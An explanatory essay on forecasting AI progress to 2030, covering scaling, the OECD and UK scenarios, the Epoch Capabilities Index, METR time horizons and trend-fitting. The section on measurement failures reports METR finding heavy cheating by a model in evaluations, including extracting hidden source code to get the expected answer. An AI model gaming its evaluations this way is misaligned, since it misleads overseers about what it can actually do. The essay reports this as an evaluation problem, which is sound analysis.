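# Fast AI progress to 2030: its drivers, its limits, and whether it stays roughly linear

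## The forecast and the terms needed to read it

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) to 2030 mostly concern general-purpose AI, which can write, program, answer questions and interpret images, unlike systems that do a single job such as playing chess. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the strongest general-purpose systems, which have improved quickly. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes this improvement on a test of PhD-level science questions. The best systems of 2023 scored only slightly above chance, and the best systems of 2025 outscored human experts.

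Many forecasters expect AI to keep improving fast until 2030. In a common version of the forecast, developers train models with more computation, let them compute for longer on each task, connect them to tools and find better methods. Good training data becomes harder to get, which offsets some of the gain, but performance still rises steadily, without explosive acceleration, towards superhuman levels on all cognitive tasks (mental work such as planning, reasoning and recall).

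### How developers build a model and put it to work

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage, developers feed it text, and the model gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of programming, because these help it predict text. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this process takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

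Larger training runs produce predictably better models. Researchers have fitted curves, called scaling laws, that relate a model's performance to its number of parameters, the amount of training data and the compute used. Developers have acted on these curves by training with more compute. According to figures cited by Hobbs and colleagues, the compute in the largest training runs has more than quadrupled every year since 2010.

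A pretrained model only continues text, so it may well follow a question with three more questions. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of instructions properly carried out and then by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts a task many times, a checker scores each attempt, and the training program makes the better kind of attempt more likely. If the task is to repair a faulty payroll program, the checker can be a set of tests that the repaired program passes or fails. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) calls areas with automatic checks like this "verifiable domains" and lists coding, parts of mathematics and games such as Go. Nobody has a checker for business strategy that is as quick and easy to run. Developers can use human ratings there, but ratings take longer to collect and raters are easier to fool.

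Since OpenAI's o1 models of 2024, developers have used RL on a growing scale to train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These models use more inference compute, the computation a trained model spends while it works on a task. Each token takes some compute, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens of working uses very roughly a hundred times as much as one that answers in 100 tokens. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) credits this extra computation with particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software and science.

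A model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. Its information about the current task is in the context window, the text it can process at once, which for some 2025 systems was as long as eight novels. When the session ends, that text is lost unless another program has saved it. This is why people often complain that current systems lack continual learning. A model that repaired a payroll program on Monday has gained no new skill from the work by Tuesday.

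Agent software is the program around the model that gives it tools and memory and lets it make repeated attempts. In the payroll repair, the model outputs a request to open a file, and the software opens it and puts the contents into the context window. The model then proposes a change, and the software applies it, runs the tests and returns the error message. This repeats until the tests pass or the budget runs out. Together, the model and software form an agent, a system that takes many steps towards a goal with little human help.

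Better methods can improve any of these stages. Algorithmic progress means improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed for a given level of performance. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by that gain. If developers quadruple training compute in a year and better methods halve the compute needed for the same result, effective compute rises eightfold.

### Four claims inside one forecast

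With those terms the forecast comes apart into four claims, and each of them can fail by itself.

In this forecast, developers keep increasing their inputs (training compute, inference compute and research effort) until 2030. One slow year would not refute this, but several consecutive years well below the past growth rate would, whether the cause was a shortage of electricity or chips, or investors losing patience.

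The forecast assumes that the inputs will keep producing capability, but a company can spend ten times as much and get little for it. Scaling laws describe past data, and Hobbs and colleagues point out that larger models might keep getting better at predicting text without getting better at anything economically useful. Gains from RL might also be limited to mathematics and coding. Either result would make the assumption false, but it can be hard to tell whether it has happened. In 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it marketed as its largest model, and charged $150 per million output tokens, against $10 for the older GPT-4o. Users of LMArena, a site where people vote between pairs of answers, did not prefer it to an updated GPT-4o, but it did substantially better than earlier models on a range of benchmarks. Optimists and sceptics could both cite the release as evidence, because nobody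 had agreed beforehand which measure would count.

Data limits slow AI progress somewhat. The Government Office for Science notes that developers may use up public human-written text before 2030, but that images, machine-generated data and practice environments for RL may supply enough to continue. The claim that data limits slow progress somewhat is usually too vague to be proved wrong. It needs to specify how many points are lost per year or how many months progress is delayed. It would then be wrong if the shortage had no measurable effect or if it nearly stopped progress.

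Under the forecast, AI capability rises by roughly the same amount each year on a chosen scale. Two common scales are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon. The ECI gives each model a single score estimated from many benchmarks. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The forecast is false if the yearly gain on the chosen scale keeps shrinking or keeps growing.

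These claims depend on one another. Investors pay for larger runs because they expect returns, so if more compute stopped improving capability, compute would probably stop growing too. But the gain could stay constant even if compute growth slowed, as long as better methods made up the difference. It could also stop being constant while the other claims remained true, if AI systems began to speed up AI research a great deal.

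### Fast, steady and explosive

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent multiplication by the same factor, whereas on an ordinary scale they represent addition of the same amount. Suppose the longest task a system can do takes a person one hour today, and that this length doubles every year. Over four years it grows from 1 hour to 2, 4, 8 and then 16. On an ordinary scale, the line bends upwards because the length increases by one hour in the first year and eight in the fourth. On a logarithmic scale, the line is straight because each doubling covers the same distance.

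"Linear" progress in AI usually means a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so task length measured in hours grows exponentially. The slope of the line shows how fast progress is, and progress is steady if the slope doesn't change. Steady progress in this sense need not be modest, because a task length that doubled every three months for five years would grow about a million-fold.

Explosive progress means that the slope keeps rising because each generation of AI helps build the next one faster. If the same one-hour system takes a year to double the first time, each later doubling could take 20% longer than the one before, the same time, or 20% less.

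| Months until task length reaches | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% slower | 12 | 26 | 44 | 64 |
| Constant doubling time | 12 | 24 | 36 | 48 |
| Each doubling 20% faster | 12 | 22 | 29 | 35 |

In the bottom row, each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before (12 months, 9.6 months, 7.7 months and so on), so the total never exceeds 12 ÷ 0.2 = 60 months. On paper, the task length becomes infinite within five years. Physical limits would interrupt this growth long before then, but this arithmetic is why it is called an "explosion". When the task length reaches four hours, the three paths are still less than five months apart, a gap that ordinary noise in test results could hide. A short record therefore cannot show whether progress is steady or explosive, so a forecaster has to look at what drives progress as well as the curve.

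The mechanism also matters because progress can accelerate without a loop in which AI improves AI. A new method or a burst of spending can speed it up once, after which it continues steadily at the faster rate.

### The published scenarios

In 2026, two public bodies published scenarios for AI in 2030. The OECD published four in February. The UK's Government Office for Science published five in June, based on three trajectories for AI capabilities.

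| Source | Path | AI systems in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Progress Stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, with detailed prompting and review |
| OECD | Progress Slows | Do well-scoped tasks of hours or days; people check important decisions |
| OECD | Progress Continues | Do many month-long professional tasks in digital settings, under high-level direction |
| OECD | Progress Accelerates | Match or surpass humans in cognitive tasks and can revise their own strategic goals |
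| Government Office for Science | Slowed | Outperform humans at a minority of cognitive tasks |
| Government Office for Science | Continued | Match most humans at most cognitive tasks and beat them in some domains |
| Government Office for Science | Taken off | Outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The OECD compares each of its scenarios to a past technology. Passenger aircraft, the parallel for a stall, got faster from 1930 to 1960 and then stayed at about 500 knots. Antibiotic discovery, the parallel for a slowdown, had a golden era from the 1940s to the 1960s and slowed once researchers had exhausted the easy finds. Computer chips, the parallel for continued progress, doubled in power about every two years for five decades. DNA sequencing, the parallel for acceleration, improved in cost efficiency at an increasing rate between 2000 and 2020 as new methods arrived.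 Sequencing machines did not design their successors, though, so Progress Accelerates is a wider category than explosive progress. Its causes include continued scaling and human breakthroughs as well as help from AI coding assistants. The British take-off trajectory is closer to an explosion in the strict sense, because in it automated AI research sets off rapid rounds of self-improvement.

The steady forecast most resembles Progress Continues and the British "continued" trajectory, and it is close to the British one even in detail. In the British trajectory, AI systems automate a large proportion of AI research, but with diminishing returns because compute and high-quality data increasingly limit the pace.

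The destination fits less well. The OECD rates nine abilities from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level, and in Progress Continues no ability gets beyond 4. Only in Progress Accelerates do the seven abilities outside robotics reach 5. The British authors likewise reserve superiority over experts at virtually everything for take-off. A forecaster who expects steady movement towards superhuman performance is in line with both bodies. One who expects to arrive there by 2030 at a steady pace is not, and would have to argue that they set the starting point too low or the slope too shallow. (With unchanged doubling times, the OECD's own rough extrapolation puts the Progress Accelerates level at about 2037.)

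Neither body assigns probabilities to its scenarios, and having four scenarios does not make each one 25% likely. The OECD judged the evidence too limited to rule out any of its scenarios. The experts it consulted mostly described levels for 2030 that match Progress Slows or Progress Continues, but with low confidence. The Government Office for Science does not assess likelihood, leaves out any intervention by the UK government, and deliberately makes its scenarios challenging so that officials can test policies against them.

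The evidence in the OECD paper also ends in October 2025 and is already dated. Its marker for a stall was AI completing four-hour software tasks at a 50% success rate by 2030, but the British paper already cites twelve-hour tasks for February 2026. Progress could still plateau, but at a higher level. The British scenarios don't include a stall, and even their lowest capability score describes systems substantially better than those of 2026.

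Bengio and colleagues similarly say progress could slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. This is not a third independent opinion, because the group drew on the OECD's research, Yoshua Bengio was one of the nine experts the OECD interviewed, and Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's lead author, advised on the British scenarios.

### The steps of a forecast

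To get from a range of scenarios to a forecast with numbers, the work goes in this order:

1. Choose a measure. "Steady" has no meaning until there is a scale for it to be steady on.
2. Fit the record on that scale, to get the past yearly gain and a sense of how uncertain it is.
3. Project each driver: training compute, reasoning training and inference compute, agent software, and algorithms. The past trend already contains all of them, so only a change in a driver's growth is a reason to bend the line.
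4. Allow for data that is harder to get, with a stated size.
5. Test whether AI research feedback is strong enough to make the slope keep rising.
6. Translate the result into tasks that people do, and attach probabilities and a date on which someone can check them.

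## Choosing a measure, and what linear means on it

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Benchmark scores are the most common evidence of AI progress, but they are a poor way to judge whether progress is steady, because a percentage can't exceed 100%.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. When Epoch launched the set in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch had by then corrected the set and cut it from 50 problems to 43, so the two scores come from slightly different tests. A straight line through these scores rises by 6.6 points a month and would have passed 100% within two weeks of the second score. Epoch has since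 declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best models.

A benchmark's top score usually follows an S-curve over time. Early models solve only a few easy questions, and later ones quickly get through most of the rest. The last few points come slowly because only the hardest questions remain, along with any that have a wrong answer key. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, Epoch AI lists a score of 35% for Claude 2 in July 2023 and 87% for Grok 4 in July 2025. After that 52-point rise, the score could rise at most 13 points in the next two years, however fast the models improved. At the bottom of the scale, as Epoch AI points out, a bad model and an extremely bad one can both score 0%. Scores therefore separate models only in the middle of the range, which models now pass through very quickly.

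### How the ECI joins benchmarks together

The ECI gets round saturation by putting many benchmarks on one scale, so that a harder test takes over where an easier one stops being useful. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which resembles item response theory, the statistics that examiners use to compare people who sat different tests. In that theory, the chance that a test-taker solves a question is

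σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and σ(0) is 0.5, so a test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark as one question, so the formula gives a model's expected score on that benchmark.

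On a benchmark with difficulty 2 and discrimination 4, a model with ability 1.5 should score σ(4 × (1.5 − 2)) = σ(−2), which is 12%. Models with abilities of 2, 2.5 and 3 should score 50%, 88% and 98%. Each model is half a unit better than the one before, but the gains are 38, 38 and 10 points. On a second benchmark with difficulty 3 and the same discrimination, the model with ability 2.5 should score 12% and the model with ability 3 should score 50%, so the gap between them is 38 points instead of 10.

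Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Their program adjusted all the unknowns until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. This only works if enough models have scores on both older and newer benchmarks, so they left out any model with results on three or fewer.

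The zero and the unit of such a scale are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, which puts GPT-5 at 2.65. The published ECI uses a different zero and unit, which put GPT-5 at 150. As with calendar years, the difference between two scores is meaningful but their ratio isn't, so a model at 150 isn't 20% more capable than a model at 125.

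Ho and colleagues concede that one number can't fully describe a model. Claude models do better than their ability scores predict on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tend to do the reverse. If the mix of benchmarks shifts towards coding, models that are good at coding will score higher on the index even if they haven't changed.

The formula also makes ability estimates sensitive to small changes in score near the top and bottom of each benchmark. Going from 98% to 99% takes about 18 times as much extra ability as going from 50% to 51%, so a few faulty questions can greatly change a strong model's estimated ability. New, hard benchmarks have the same problem with low scores. Few models have done well on them yet, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their fit overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.

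Even so, when they plotted the best models by release date, estimated ability rose in a roughly straight line. They estimated ability without using dates or training compute, so the formula did not force the line to be straight.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In the original suite, they took humans between 1 second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

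METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first pays skilled contractors, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. For most tasks, it then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt doesn't distort much. Where it lacks reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

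Next, METR connects the model to agent software and runs it six times on each task, and automatic checks score the results. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time:

σ(s(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

In this formula, t is the time a person needs, s is the steepness of the curve and h is the 50% time horizon. If h is four hours and s is 0.7, the model has a 50% chance of completing a four-hour task, an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour task. Its 80% horizon is one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon, so a forecast that doesn't state its threshold could be off by a factor of four for that reason alone.

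This formula has the same form as the ECI's, with the logarithm of the horizon as ability and the logarithm of the task length as difficulty. The ECI's difficulty values have to be inferred from AI results, whereas METR measures task length by timing people.

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about four hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The person is also more like a new hire than someone who already knows the project. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model can be much more reliable on some tasks than on others of the same length. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

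### One path on three scales

Suppose a model's 50% horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months, roughly the pace of recent estimates. After m months the horizon is 2^(m/4) hours, and its base-2 logarithm is m/4, so growth is again exponential in hours and linear in doublings. The last column below adds a third scale by applying METR's formula, with the same steepness of 0.7, to a fixed benchmark consisting only of 16-hour tasks.

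| Year | Horizon in hours | Doublings since the start | Score on 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 6% |
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 33% |
| 2 | 64 | 6 | 80% |
| 3 | 512 | 9 | 97% |

Progress in the same models can be correctly described in three ways. The yearly gain keeps growing when measured in hours, but stays at 3 doublings when measured in doublings. On the benchmark, the yearly gains are 27, 47 and 17 points, so progress speeds up and then slows down.

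The ECI belongs with the column of doublings. Ho and colleagues found a nearly linear relation between their ability scores and the logarithm of METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that about five points on the published index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. A chart of horizons in hours looks more alarming than a chart of the ECI mostly because their vertical axes use different scales.

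### Do equal steps mean equal progress?

A serious objection is that test results may rank models without showing how much better one is than another. If so, it makes no sense to ask whether the yearly gains are equal.

The algebra of the ECI shows where the difficulty lies. Define a new ability score φ = e^θ and a new difficulty B = e^b. The expected score becomes

φ^a / (φ^a + B^a),

which equals σ(a(θ − b)) for every model and every benchmark. The two versions predict exactly the same results, so no test score could favour one over the other. But if θ rises by 0.55 units a year, the rate that Ho and colleagues estimate, then φ grows by 73% a year. The first scale has steady progress and the second has exponential progress. People chose the first because the logistic curve is simple and conventional, and the data didn't make the choice for them.

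Hours have a true zero and a familiar unit, but treating capability as proportional to them gives strange results. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, twice the figure for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released only two months before. On a proportional scale, capability would have grown as much in those two months as in the whole earlier history of AI. Hardly anyone believes that, which is a good reason to prefer the logarithm of hours.

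Equal steps in the logarithm may not be equal either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. The relation turned out to be nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By Lee's figures, GPT-4 could do tasks of 4 minutes and o1, 21 months later, tasks of 40. Most of that climb crossed the flat stretch, so it probably took less improvement than the next tenfold increase did. (Fithian's finding matters less for projections from 2026, because the best models are now well past 30 minutes.)

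The best reply is to choose a scale by what forecasters need it for, without trying to find the true unit of intelligence. "Some model will have an 80% horizon of 40 hours by the end of 2028" is true or false however the axis is drawn, and it means something to a person who has to plan around it. METR's scale has this advantage because it rates tasks by how long they take humans, which doesn't depend on how AIs perform.

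Some features of the record also remain when the scale changes. If the slope jumps, it still jumps after any smooth stretching of the axis that keeps better models above worse ones. A path that goes to infinity by a fixed date does so whether it is measured in hours or in doublings. A gentle bend, however, depends on the scale, because a suitable stretch can always straighten it.

The ECI has risen in a roughly straight line over time, though it wasn't designed to. This is a reason to extrapolate, even if the unit is a convention. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because people design new benchmarks to be just hard enough for the next few models, and a steady supply of slightly harder tests could help produce a straight line.

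The reply works only for forecasts that name a scale. Without a scale, the claim that AI will improve "as much" in the next three years as in the last three has no definite meaning.

### Where the instruments fail

METR's method requires tasks that the model fails. If a model succeeds at most tasks of every length, the fitted curve crosses 50% somewhere beyond the longest ones, and a time horizon of 20 hours may fit the results about as well as one of 100. In January 2026 METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the next month it described the larger suite as nearly saturated. Lee gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. In May METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

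Cheating has made the horizon even harder to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same type of agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured horizon depends greatly on how evaluators treat such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
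|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the attempts leaves no data at all for several of the long tasks, hence the absurd interval. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. From 11.3 to 270 hours is more than four and a half doublings, so at one doubling every four months the choice of scoring rule is worth about 18 months of progress. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.)

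The human times are uncertain too. *Against the METR graph* (Witkin) objects that METR relies on a very small and biased sample of people and on unrealistic tasks, which rarely punish mistakes and never involve working with anyone else. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than real work. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much the uncertainty in the human times matters. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant.

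This makes sense, because a mistake that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor shifts a line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. So the chart is a better guide to the pace of progress than to what a given model can do. The test did not cover one possible bias. If METR's stronger contractors did the harder tasks, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the slope would be wrong.

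Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to METR's tests. Longer tasks let the tests measure greater capabilities, but each human attempt at a month-long task takes a month of a skilled person's time. Open-ended tasks need human judges. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider a single one useful. Like a zero on any other benchmark, this result shows little about how far the models still have to go.

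For a forecast made in late 2026, the ECI is probably the better scale to fit. Epoch can add harder benchmarks as old ones saturate, and the index doesn't depend on finding people to do month-long tasks. The forecast should state which edition of the index it uses, because new benchmarks can change old scores. Time horizons are better for explaining what a score means in terms of work. But the conversion of five ECI points per doubling of the time horizon comes from models that METR could measure, so above 16 hours it is an extrapolation.

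## Fitting a trend to past results

To fit a trend is to find the line or curve that passes closest to a set of past scores. For time horizons, METR fits the line

log₂ h = a + bt,

where h is a model's 50% horizon and t is its release date in years. The slope b is the number of doublings per year, and 1/b is the doubling time. A spreadsheet can do this in an instant, but the answer depends heavily on what a person decides beforehand: which models to include, where to start, which curves to try and how to choose between them.

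### The start date

METR puts the horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes, that of the November 2023 version at 3.6 minutes, and that of Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 320 minutes. The horizon doubled about 6.5 times between either version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. A line drawn from the March version spreads those doublings over 32 months, or five months each, while a line from the November version spreads them over 25 months, or less than four months each.

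METR fits its trends to every record-setting model, but the results still depend heavily on the start date. In January 2026, METR compared fits on its old set of 170 tasks and its new set of 228. The last two columns below use the new tasks. The final column extends each trend from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon in February 2026 and counts 2,000 hours as a working year.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year | Horizon at the end of 2030 |
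|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 3 working years |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 80 working years |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | 7,000 working years |

On the new tasks, moving the start date from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time by more than half. The doubling time gets shorter with each later start, whereas a constant growth rate would make the three rows agree apart from noise. This suggests that growth has sped up and that a single line fitted from 2019 understates the recent pace.

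The 89-day figure is somewhat doubtful, though. METR gives no confidence interval for it (the interval for the fit since 2023 is 107 to 161 days). METR also re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the new tasks. This lowered the two GPT-4 horizons by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so the choice of tasks alone made the trend line steeper. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to 20%, so the January doubling times are probably a little too short.

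Starting in 2024 also means that much of the early growth falls in the flat stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. Horizons rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, both beyond that stretch, horizons doubled about every 113 days. That is slower than doubling every 89 days but much faster than every 196.

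### How Epoch tested for a bend

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* compared curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2.

Epoch prepared each series of results in four ways. One version kept only the models that beat every earlier model, and another kept the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The other two tracked the best score available on each day, one by holding it flat until the next record and the other by drawing a straight line up to that record. The straight lines help because more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress. Epoch's main conclusions were the same for all four versions.

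It then fitted eight curves to each version. In the formulas below, y is the score, t is the number of years since the first observation, and the other letters are fitted parameters.

| Curve | Formula | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant within each group |
| Piecewise line | A single line, or one with a break at the best-fitting date | Constant, with at most one change |
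| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Rises at a pace that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

Because METR's measure is already a logarithm, the exponential in the table would mean that the number of doublings per year itself grows exponentially.

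A curve with more adjustable numbers can nearly always get closer to the points it is fitted to, so a close fit proves little. Epoch therefore used expanding-window validation, which tests each curve on results later than those it was fitted to. For the ECI, it fitted every curve to the scores up to June 2024 and measured how far the predictions missed the later scores. It then added one observation, refitted the curves, and repeated this to the end of the record. It ranked the curves mainly by their root mean square error (the square root of the average squared miss) over the six months after each cut-off. Finally, it dropped observations to see whether the ranking depended on a few of them. Any curve that beat the top-ranked curve in at least 5% of these trials counted as one of the best.

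The ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence that progress had sped up rather than followed a single straight line from 2023. Across the three, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models.

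WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up, and a single line fitted its results best. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that Epoch suggests developers' recent RL training has not focused on. But the data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the test could easily have missed a speed-up, and the result is weak evidence of steady progress. It is still consistent with the suspicion that the speed-up may be narrower than it looks, since the other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers.

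joelbkr, in *Straight lines on graphs*, a METR researcher's blog post, takes that suspicion further. He thinks the tasks that best distinguish recent models have come to resemble the tasks that companies train on, so a more representative set would show slower progress. He also thinks some of METR's harder tasks favour AI because they let it check its score as it works. And with only about 20 effective data points, a bend in METR's trend could be luck. Luck is a poor explanation for a bend that also appears in the ECI and the mathematics index, but his point about the choice of tasks applies to all three.

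Epoch's validation has its own weakness, hindsight. Epoch hid the later scores from the fitting program, but the people who chose the list of curves in 2026 already knew that reasoning models had done well. The date of the bend isn't settled either. A separate analysis by Epoch AI finds that growth sped up by 90% in April 2024 on the ECI and by 40% in October 2024 on METR's time horizon. The reasoning split suggests that reasoning models caused the bend, but the ECI's best-fitting date is five months before OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, in September 2024.

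Epoch also could not rule out a rate that keeps rising. On any single measure, several of the accelerating curves predicted about as well as the two lines. The two shapes are hard to tell apart because they can stay close for years. Suppose the ECI rose by 8 points a year until April 2024 and by 15 a year afterwards. A smooth curve whose yearly rate was 8 in mid-2023 and climbed by 3.5 every year after that would stay within two points of it from mid-2023 to late 2026. Epoch's confidence interval for a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, runs from 151.5 to 158.4, so measurement error could easily hide the difference. By mid-2030, however, the smooth curve would be 42 points higher.

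### An S-curve through the same points

A fit can also point the other way. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted

h = γσ(δ₁t + δ₂),

where σ is the same logistic function as in METR's own formula and γ is a ceiling. This curve grows almost exponentially at first, climbs fastest at its inflection point, where it has reached half the ceiling, and then levels off. Their best fit put the inflection at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

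An exponential and an S-curve can both fit these points because they are nearly identical until shortly before the inflection. METR had rejected S-curves for this reason, since it saw no sign of slowing, and without one, tiny differences in the data lead to very different ceilings. Only results from the most recent models can distinguish the two curves, and how much those results count depends on how the fit measures error.

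METR minimises squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, whereas Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself. For example, a curve might give 6 minutes for an older model whose measured horizon is 3 minutes, and 150 minutes for a newer one whose measured horizon is 170. The errors in minutes are 3 and 20, so after squaring, the newer model counts about 44 times as much as the older one. On a logarithmic scale, the errors are 1 and 0.18 doublings, and the older model counts about 30 times as much. A fit in minutes therefore mostly follows the last few models, which in 2025 happened to lie close to a straight line on a linear scale.

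METR's choice suits the data better. Its confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, so the errors are proportional to the horizon. A 20-minute error matters little for a model with a three-hour horizon but is far too large for one with a three-minute horizon. Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential, but they calculated both on the points used for fitting, and in the units in which their own curve was fitted to minimise error. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

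Later models are a better test of the S-curve. Its inflection is in June 2025, at half its ceiling, so it allows the horizon to double only once more after that. On METR's old tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July, which implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 then had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks. That is above the ceiling, but its interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes includes values below it.

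The S-curve with an inflection in mid-2025 has failed, because Claude Opus 4.6 was far above it. METR measured the model's time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, and even the lower end of the interval that Lee gives is five hours. The estimate falls to 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks that METR has made public, and fitting other reasonable curves to the success rates lowers recent horizons by up to 35%. The switch to new tasks also raised some scores, but by much less than the gap between the measurement and the S-curve.

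Ge and colleagues also proposed a more careful model, in which two technologies multiply each other:

h = γ₁ · b(t) · (1 + γ₂ · r(t)).

Here b is the ability of the base model and r is the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for models that don't reason. Both follow S-curves, with inflections at 21 November 2024 for b and 6 June 2026 for r. The projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. METR's tasks can't test this, because they were too easy for the best models by May. But the best ECI score kept rising in the autumn of 2026, so there is no plateau yet, although a few months is a short time for one to show.

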